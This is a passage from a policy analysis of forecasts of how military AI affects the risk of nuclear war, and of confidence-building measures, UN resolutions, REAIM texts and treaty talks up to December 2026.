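The overall probability must therefore lie between the two conditional ones, so someone who gives 5 per cent overall, 8 per cent with AI and 6 per cent without it has made a mistake. Such mistakes are common even among careful people. Williams and colleagues dropped at least one answer from 50 of their 151 participants because it was incoherent or contradicted the written explanation, although the dropped answers made up fewer than 5 per cent of the forecasts they analysed.

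A coherent conditional forecast can still mislead, because governments may adopt AI for reasons that also make war likelier. Suppose the next twenty years are equally likely to be tense or calm. The chance of war is 5 per cent if they are tense and 1 per cent if they are calm, and AI makes no difference to either figure. Governments put AI into early warning in 80 per cent of tense futures and 20 per cent of calm ones. Then

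$$P(W \mid A) = 0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 1\% = 4.2\%,$$

$$P(W \mid \text{not } A) = 0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 1.8\%.$$

Adopting AI appears to more than double the risk even though it has no effect. To avoid this error, the question should hold the level of tension fixed or cover only changes that AI itself would cause.

Williams and colleagues used ordinary conditional forecasts for possible events. The median expert's estimate of a nuclear catastrophe rose fourfold if someone deliberately detonated a nuclear weapon before 2030, and threefold if a state did so because it wrongly believed it was under attack. The median did not change if the detonation was accidental, and about 15 per cent of participants lowered their estimate because they thought the shock would push governments to act.

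The median participant also didn't change their forecast on the assumption that missile submarines became easier to detect. This fits poorly with the argument that AI could cause nuclear war by exposing second-strike forces. But participants disagreed about the direction of the effect, and "easier to detect" could mean anything from slightly better sonar to the ability to find every submarine. A question about whether a rival could track most of a state's submarines for a week would test the argument better.

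### With a measure and without it

The most useful comparison for policy is between the risk with a proposed measure and the risk without it. In their second survey, Williams and colleagues asked only about the effect each measure itself would have, to avoid the problem with tense and calm futures. One of the six general measures concerned AI. Under it, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would develop a joint framework for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command and agree to a moratorium on high-risk uses.

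| Measure | Cut in risk, median expert | Cut in risk, median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Secure communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
| Reviews by each state of how its weapons could be used by mistake | 20% | 10% |
| Joint AI framework and moratorium | 20% | 7% |
| All six general measures together | 50% | 42% |

This is the closest any of these surveys comes to forecasting how AI affects the risk of nuclear war. If the experts are right, roughly a fifth of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe comes from problems that this agreement would remove. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 4 to 40 per cent. Superforecasters thought the share was much smaller.

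The figures don't show that AI in nuclear command is harmful overall. The moratorium would cover only high-risk uses, so better warning software could still go ahead if it passed the assessment. Perhaps for that reason, no expert in the analysis thought the moratorium would increase the risk, whereas about one in twelve thought that ending the American president's sole authority to launch would. Testing the view that AI can stabilize a crisis would require a survey question about a ban on all AI in early warning.

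The comparison can help a government even when forecasters disagree about the overall risk. The median expert thought the AI measure would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, and the median superforecaster by 0.04. Since a catastrophe would kill at least 10 million people, the measure would save at least 50,000 lives on average by the experts' estimate and 4,000 by the superforecasters'. If the measure has few drawbacks, it is worth adopting on either estimate, but if it meant giving up warning software that also prevents wars, the decision would depend heavily on which estimate is right. The experts gave a 20 per cent chance that the five states would adopt it soon, and the superforecasters 9 per cent.

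### Do such numbers mislead?

*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that with frontier AI nobody can list all the possible harmful events, let alone estimate their probabilities, so probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning. This is a serious problem for an analyst who adds up separate paths to war, but less serious for a forecast that two nuclear powers will exchange fire before 2030, because that forecast covers every path to the event, including those nobody has imagined. The forecaster still has to guess how much to allow for unimagined paths.

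Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that human extinction caused by AI is too unlike past events for base rates to help, and that no theory is good enough to derive its probability. They conclude that such estimates are not justified enough to inform policy. War is easier to forecast than extinction because there are many past wars and crises to count. But the objection applies strongly to forecasts of how AI changes the risk of war, because there is no record of how often AI has turned a crisis into a war between major powers.

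Carnegie's results also support the critics. Participants said they were very unsure how a crisis would escalate, yet their estimates implied a 70 to 75 per cent chance that any all-out nuclear war would follow the single path they considered most likely. They also disagreed about which path that was, choosing at least five different ones in each scenario. Carnegie found no relationship between participants' fields of expertise and their estimates.

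Carnegie nevertheless opposes giving up on forecasting. It thinks the disagreement comes from how poorly anyone understands escalation, and that removing the numbers would only hide it. Leaders also act on probabilities whether or not anyone scores them. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies saw a 50 per cent chance in autumn 2022 that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. That estimate apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against using them.

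Verbal forecasts can mislead as badly as numerical ones. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30 per cent but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean that the odds were good. In a 2018 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance.

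A compromise is to report ignorance separately from probability. Lohn, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND paper, recommends this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief published by the Georgetown research centre CSET. The brief gives the example of a die with one side known to show stars, two sides known not to, and three unknown. The evidence supports a "belief" of 1/6 that the die will land on stars. The "plausibility" is 4/6, because up to four sides could have stars. The difference, 3/6, measures how much is unknown.

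The same approach could describe how likely it is that a particular AI adviser makes leaders more willing to escalate. If the belief were 0.1 and the plausibility 0.7, officials could readily adopt a cheap safeguard that is worthwhile above a probability of 0.05 and put off one that is worthwhile only above 0.8. If a safeguard's threshold fell between 0.1 and 0.7, they would need better evidence, but a single estimate of 0.4 would hide that need.

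Carnegie also advises leaders to ask for the full range of their advisers' estimates and for the path each adviser thinks most likely. Two advisers may both estimate 10 per cent, one because software might mistake an exercise for an attack, and the other because the rival's leader might gamble on striking first. A hotline could help with the first danger but would do little about the second.

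## Has assessment led to measures that reduce risk?

Governments can agree on a safeguard without agreeing on the probability of war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline in 1963 because messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, a danger that was clear without a forecast. People who study military AI have proposed similar safeguards. As of December 2026, governments have endorsed several of them on paper, but the states with the strongest forces have accepted very little.

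### Collisions and mock attacks at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and each side's aircraft practised attacks on the other's ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past the American carrier *Essex*. A captain who sees a bomber approaching can't tell a practice run from a real attack until it is nearly too late to respond.

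In 1968 the United States proposed talks on incidents at sea, and the Soviet Union accepted in late 1970. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

Its rules closely matched the incidents. A ship watching another had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could no longer simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each navy had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés would exchange information about collisions, and officers from both navies would meet every year to review how the rules were working.

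The two navies knew from experience what Kaplan and Garrick call the scenarios, and could count how often the first step occurred. They never had to agree on how likely a collision was to lead to war.

John Lehman, then US Navy Secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He ran one of the two navies, so he wasn't a neutral judge. Better relations in the 1970s may also have reduced incidents, but relations had worsened again by the early 1980s, which suggests that the rules helped too.

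Close encounters happen often enough for a navy to measure whether a rule works. Suppose there are 100 in the year before an agreement and 70 in the year after. If the underlying rate hadn't changed and the encounters were independent, a gap that large would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. Two years of counting can therefore give decent evidence, whereas detecting a doubling in the risk of war could take centuries.

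Conditions also favoured the agreement. Neither navy gained from a collision, so the two sides were probably in something like the assurance game, in which reassurance works. A lookout could see whether the other ship obeyed the rules. The negotiators left out the hardest issues, including a fixed minimum distance and the movements of submerged submarines.

Horowitz and Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. The limit on behaviour transfers most easily, because a lookout can see how close a drone flies but can't see which software is controlling it. A government would be responsible for keeping its drones at a safe distance, whether a person or software was steering them. Programmers could write the limit into the software, which might follow it more reliably than a risk-taking pilot would.

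### What each proposed measure would do

Most proposals for military AI are confidence-building measures. Each answers a different risk, and most have a weakness that their Cold War models lacked.

**Notification** is meant to stop a rival from mistaking an exercise for preparations to attack. A navy about to test a large swarm of drones could announce the place and dates, and its rival could then prepare its analysts and warning software for the test. Washington and Moscow have had an agreement since 1988 to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles. But a state could also use a notice as cover for an attack, so a rival would be unwise to switch off its warning software on the announced dates.

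**Incident reports** help a military find a fault before it recurs. A prompt report to another country can also keep that country from mistaking a malfunction for a deliberate act, though how much this helps depends on how often governments lie in such reports.

Suppose an armed drone crosses a border, and the government on the other side thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody ordered it to. A message then arrives blaming the software. If the sender would report 90 per cent of real malfunctions, but would also use the same excuse for 60 per cent of deliberate intrusions, the chance that this one was deliberate is still

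$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 22\%.$$

If the sender makes the excuse for only 5 per cent of deliberate intrusions, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. The two governments could make false excuses harder by agreeing in advance to share the drone's flight log, although the log might reveal something about how the drone works.

A trusted reporting system also makes silence look incriminating. With the same figures, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate rises from 30 to about 80 per cent if no message arrives. A government still trying to find out what its own drone did could then look guilty. The rules should therefore let it report early that it is investigating, without having to name a cause.

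**Hotlines** let leaders ask what happened before they respond. They can't interrupt two automated systems that exchange fire within seconds, but they may help prevent a second clash, especially if both systems stop after the first exchange and wait for an officer's decision. Hotlines also work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

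**Marking** would show that a vehicle is operating without direct human control. Ships already use a similar signal. A ship that can't manoeuvre properly shows two red lights at night so that others keep clear. A patrol boat's crew might likewise avoid testing the reactions of a marked drone. However, a rival might feel freer to jam or seize a vessel if it knows nobody is on board or watching closely. A mark can also be wrong, because operators can switch many systems between remote control and autonomy in a moment.

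**Human control of nuclear use** is meant to prevent a machine from launching nuclear weapons on a false warning. It is the simplest of these measures to state and one of the hardest to check, because outsiders can't see whether a state is keeping its promise about who decides. It also covers only the final decision to launch. If AI filters the warnings and drafts the options, a president can base that decision on a machine's mistake.

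### Nuclear decisions

President Biden and President Xi took up the last of these measures when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement included no inspections or agreed definition of human control, and it did not cover early warning. Its main value may be as a starting point, since officials can now discuss what it covers without first having to agree on the principle.

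A year later, most UN members tried to go further. On 1 December, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), in which it demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations.

No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, reports that France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS still considers the resolution a key platform for further talks about the human role in these systems.

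These nine states do not necessarily want machines to launch their missiles. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear use. The resolution is broader than both that promise and the Lima statement because it covers whole systems of command and communication. A government might accept human control of the launch decision and still refuse to let the General Assembly set rules for its radars. The Assembly also made its demand "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that nuclear-armed states have little wish to see attached to rules about software.

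### Five votes against a meeting

The Assembly asked for much less in its broader resolution on military AI, Resolution 80/58, which encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks and set up three days of informal talks in Geneva. Presenting the text to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, the Dutch delegate described those talks as the main new element. He promised a gradual approach with no fixed endpoint, as recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

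The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with Russia and the United States opposed. The United States had voted for a similar resolution the year before (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States said that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It argued that the resolution could be a first step towards centralised control over an important technology and over American soldiers, which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It also argued that the United States already sets the "gold standard" for military AI, and pointed out that its armed forces were the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI in military operations. It welcomed talks outside the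 UN with other countries.

Russia objected for different reasons. Its delegate told the committee that the draft promoted an "exclusively Western approach" built on responsible use, with criteria unknown to international humanitarian law. He called it unacceptable to exaggerate the risks, arguing that AI in weapons can make errors and miscalculation less likely. He said the existing UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost. He also feared a repeat of the May 2025 consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, where he said a limited number of states had restated familiar positions.

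Some states that abstained also had doubts. Iran's delegate argued that understanding of AI's effects on peace was still limited and that a comprehensive study should come before any decision on new law. He worried that a few countries would monopolise the technology, and that the term "responsible" use was vague and could be used to restrict other countries. Belarus complained that the text didn't define its key concepts and preferred to work through existing forums.

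Parts of these objections are testable claims about risk. Russia's view that AI reduces miscalculation is close to the argument that AI can steady relations between states. Running new warning software alongside the old would provide evidence for or against Russia's view. Iran's request for a study is an argument for assessment. The American explanation is harder to test because it concerns who should make the rules and contains no estimate of the danger. Better evidence about escalation probably wouldn't have changed the vote.

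### The text from A Coruña

The REAIM summits are outside the UN and so avoid the main American objection. The third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, produced *Pathways to Action*, which contains the fullest set of measures that any large group of governments has endorsed. *Pathways to Action* lists miscalculation, loss of control and escalation among the risks, takes note of GC REAIM's report and recommends steps for governments.

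Under paragraph 14, governments should "consider" risk assessments before they deploy AI-enabled systems and update those assessments as the systems and threats change. The assessments would take into account "specific legal, humanitarian and operational risks". Escalation could count as an "operational" risk on a generous reading, but a ministry could also follow the paragraph exactly without considering how a rival would react to its new system.

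Paragraph 23 recommends voluntary confidence-building measures against misunderstanding, miscalculation and unintended escalation. Governments could share their policies and risk assessment methods, hold joint tabletop exercises, visit each other's facilities and consider ways to communicate in a crisis. Paragraph 18 includes incident reporting, but as a national measure, so a military could keep all its reports to itself. The document does not mention nuclear weapons.

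The separation of paragraphs 14 and 23 matters in practice. An assessment of a new air-defence system might show that a rival would have forty seconds to recognise a malfunction, and the two governments would then know how fast their hotline had to be. If the assessors never consider the rival, the officials who design the hotline will have to guess how fast it must be.

REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsing states, down from 63 for the 2024 Seoul summit's document. The United States, China and Russia are not on the list. The United States had endorsed the Seoul document, so its dislike of UN rules cannot fully explain its absence.

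Which states endorsed the text matters more than how many did, because a confidence-building measure needs both sides of a rivalry to take part. Britain, France and Pakistan were the only nuclear-armed states to endorse it, so it doesn't include any pair of nuclear rivals. India did not endorse it, and neither did any other nuclear-armed state that Britain or France might face in a crisis.

It does connect Greece and Turkey, whose fighters have confronted each other over the Aegean for decades. Two collided in 2006, killing a Greek pilot. Both governments could try notification or a drone hotline there under paragraph 23, and count dangerous encounters before and after. Because NATO membership gives them channels that India and Pakistan lack, success in the Aegean would be only modest evidence that the same measures would work in Kashmir, though still more than anyone has now.

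### Geneva, June to November 2026

The informal talks that the Assembly had requested took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. They were the first UN gathering on military AI as a whole, and the United States did not attend. Klare reports that participants discussed measures including a binding ban on AI in targeting, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Participants couldn't agree on a measure, but most wanted to continue the talks.

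Participants started from the UN Secretary-General's 2025 summary of governments' views, which contains no estimates of which dangers are most likely or which measures would reduce them most. Without such estimates, it is unsurprising that they discussed both a ban and an exchange of leaflets in the same session.

Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the talks could grow into a single permanent forum on military AI. They expect this to be difficult because existing initiatives are fragmented and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

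On 30 October 2026 the First Committee took a small step in that direction by approving a third resolution on military AI, with 171 votes in favour, compared with 166 in committee the year before. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. A dialogue with a fixed agenda could consider one measure at a time, which the June talks did not do.

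States dealt with autonomous weapons in a separate and much more bitter process. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records wide support in October in the General Assembly, where a majority is enough to adopt a resolution. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which meet in Geneva, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

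*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the drafting at the convention's November review conference. Løvold favours a treaty and harshly criticises the result, but his account shows how the need for consensus weakened the text. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the early hours of Saturday 21 November, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. About ninety minutes later, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

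The final mandate gives an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. It is still undecided whether the instrument will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion.

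That disagreement is about law, so a risk assessment could settle little of it. Even a binding instrument on autonomous weapons would not cover software that advises a general or tracks a rival's missile launchers.

### An alert system for Washington and Beijing

The United States has been more open to dealing directly with China. ABC News reports a September 2026 proposal for a system through which the two countries would alert each other to AI safety problems serious enough to endanger national security. UNIDIR's Geiss cited it as a sign that worries about AI are moving the major powers to act.

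This fits the American preference for talks outside the UN, and two governments can agree more easily than 128. How much it would do for peace between them depends on what triggers an alert. If it covered only dangerous civilian models or criminal hackers, it would be useful for other reasons but would not help a captain who has just seen a Chinese drone turn towards his ship. To reduce the risk in such an encounter, the system would have to cover military malfunctions, alert someone with authority within minutes and keep working when relations are bad.

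### What came from evidence and what from politics

A measure is based on an assessment if officials can describe a way military AI could lead to war, give some reason to think the measure prevents it, and would choose differently if the evidence changed. By that standard, governments have relied quite often on risk identification but hardly ever on risk assessment.

*Pathways to Action* comes closest to showing that assessment has led to such measures. Governments took note of an expert report, listed miscalculation and escalation as risks, and recommended steps against them, but they did not rank the risks or the steps. The only estimates of how much such steps would reduce risk come from Williams and colleagues, who found that experts expected a secure communications network to cut nuclear risk by about a quarter. In the A Coruña text, crisis communication is the last of four suggestions,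 and governments need only consider it.

The Lima statement needed no estimate of the risk, because letting a machine decide on nuclear war would be so dangerous that a government could reject it on theory alone. Several governments had already said that they had no plans to allow it. The promise was also easy to make, because neither president had to give up a system that his country was known to be using.

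Politics explains the UN votes better than assessment does. The United States switched from yes to no within a year, although the new text added little beyond three days of meetings. The change of administration would explain the switch, whereas no published finding about military AI would. On the nuclear command resolution, six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against and none voted in favour. Owning nuclear weapons can't explain every vote, since 44 states without them also voted against or abstained. A shared dislike of outside interference seems the likelier reason for the six nuclear-armed states' opposition. Secret assessments could have shown these states that their own systems are safe, but six rivals with very different systems would all have had to reach that conclusion.

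A measure adopted for political reasons can still be useful. The 1972 agreement also depended on politics, since Moscow took more than two years to accept talks, and the signing came at a summit where both leaders wanted a visible result from détente. But the negotiators knew from earlier collisions what to put in it. Even two governments willing to reach an agreement on military AI would lack that kind of record. They could copy the rules on safe distances, but they would have little evidence about how to word a malfunction report, or how long a warning officer needs to reject bad advice from a machine.

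The table sets out where the main measures stood in December 2026.

| Risk | Measure | Evidence behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and ships provoke each other at close range | Rules on distance and mock attacks | Good for crewed ships since 1972, untested for autonomous ones | Proposed |
| A rival mistakes an exercise for an attack | Advance notice | Long practice with missile launches and naval exercises | No agreement specific to AI |
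| A malfunction looks deliberate | Hotline and prompt incident reports | Experts expect secure communications to cut nuclear risk; no test with AI incidents | Crisis communication in REAIM's paragraph 23, voluntary; US-Chinese alert system proposed |
| The same fault keeps recurring | Incident reports within each force | Warnings about old data before the Minab strike went unheeded | REAIM's paragraph 18, voluntary |
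| Others can't tell whether a person is in control | Marking of autonomous vehicles | Analogy with ships' lights | Proposed |
| A machine launches nuclear weapons | Human control of nuclear use | Mostly theory, and past false alarms | US-Chinese statement of 2024; resolution 80/23, without the vote of any nuclear-armed state |
| A force fields a system that makes crises worse | Risk assessment before use | Useful for comparing safeguards, weak for predicting war | REAIM's paragraph 14, 45 endorsers, escalation not named |
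| An autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target | International instrument | Mainly legal and humanitarian argument | Expert group to draft in 2027 and 2028, legal force undecided |
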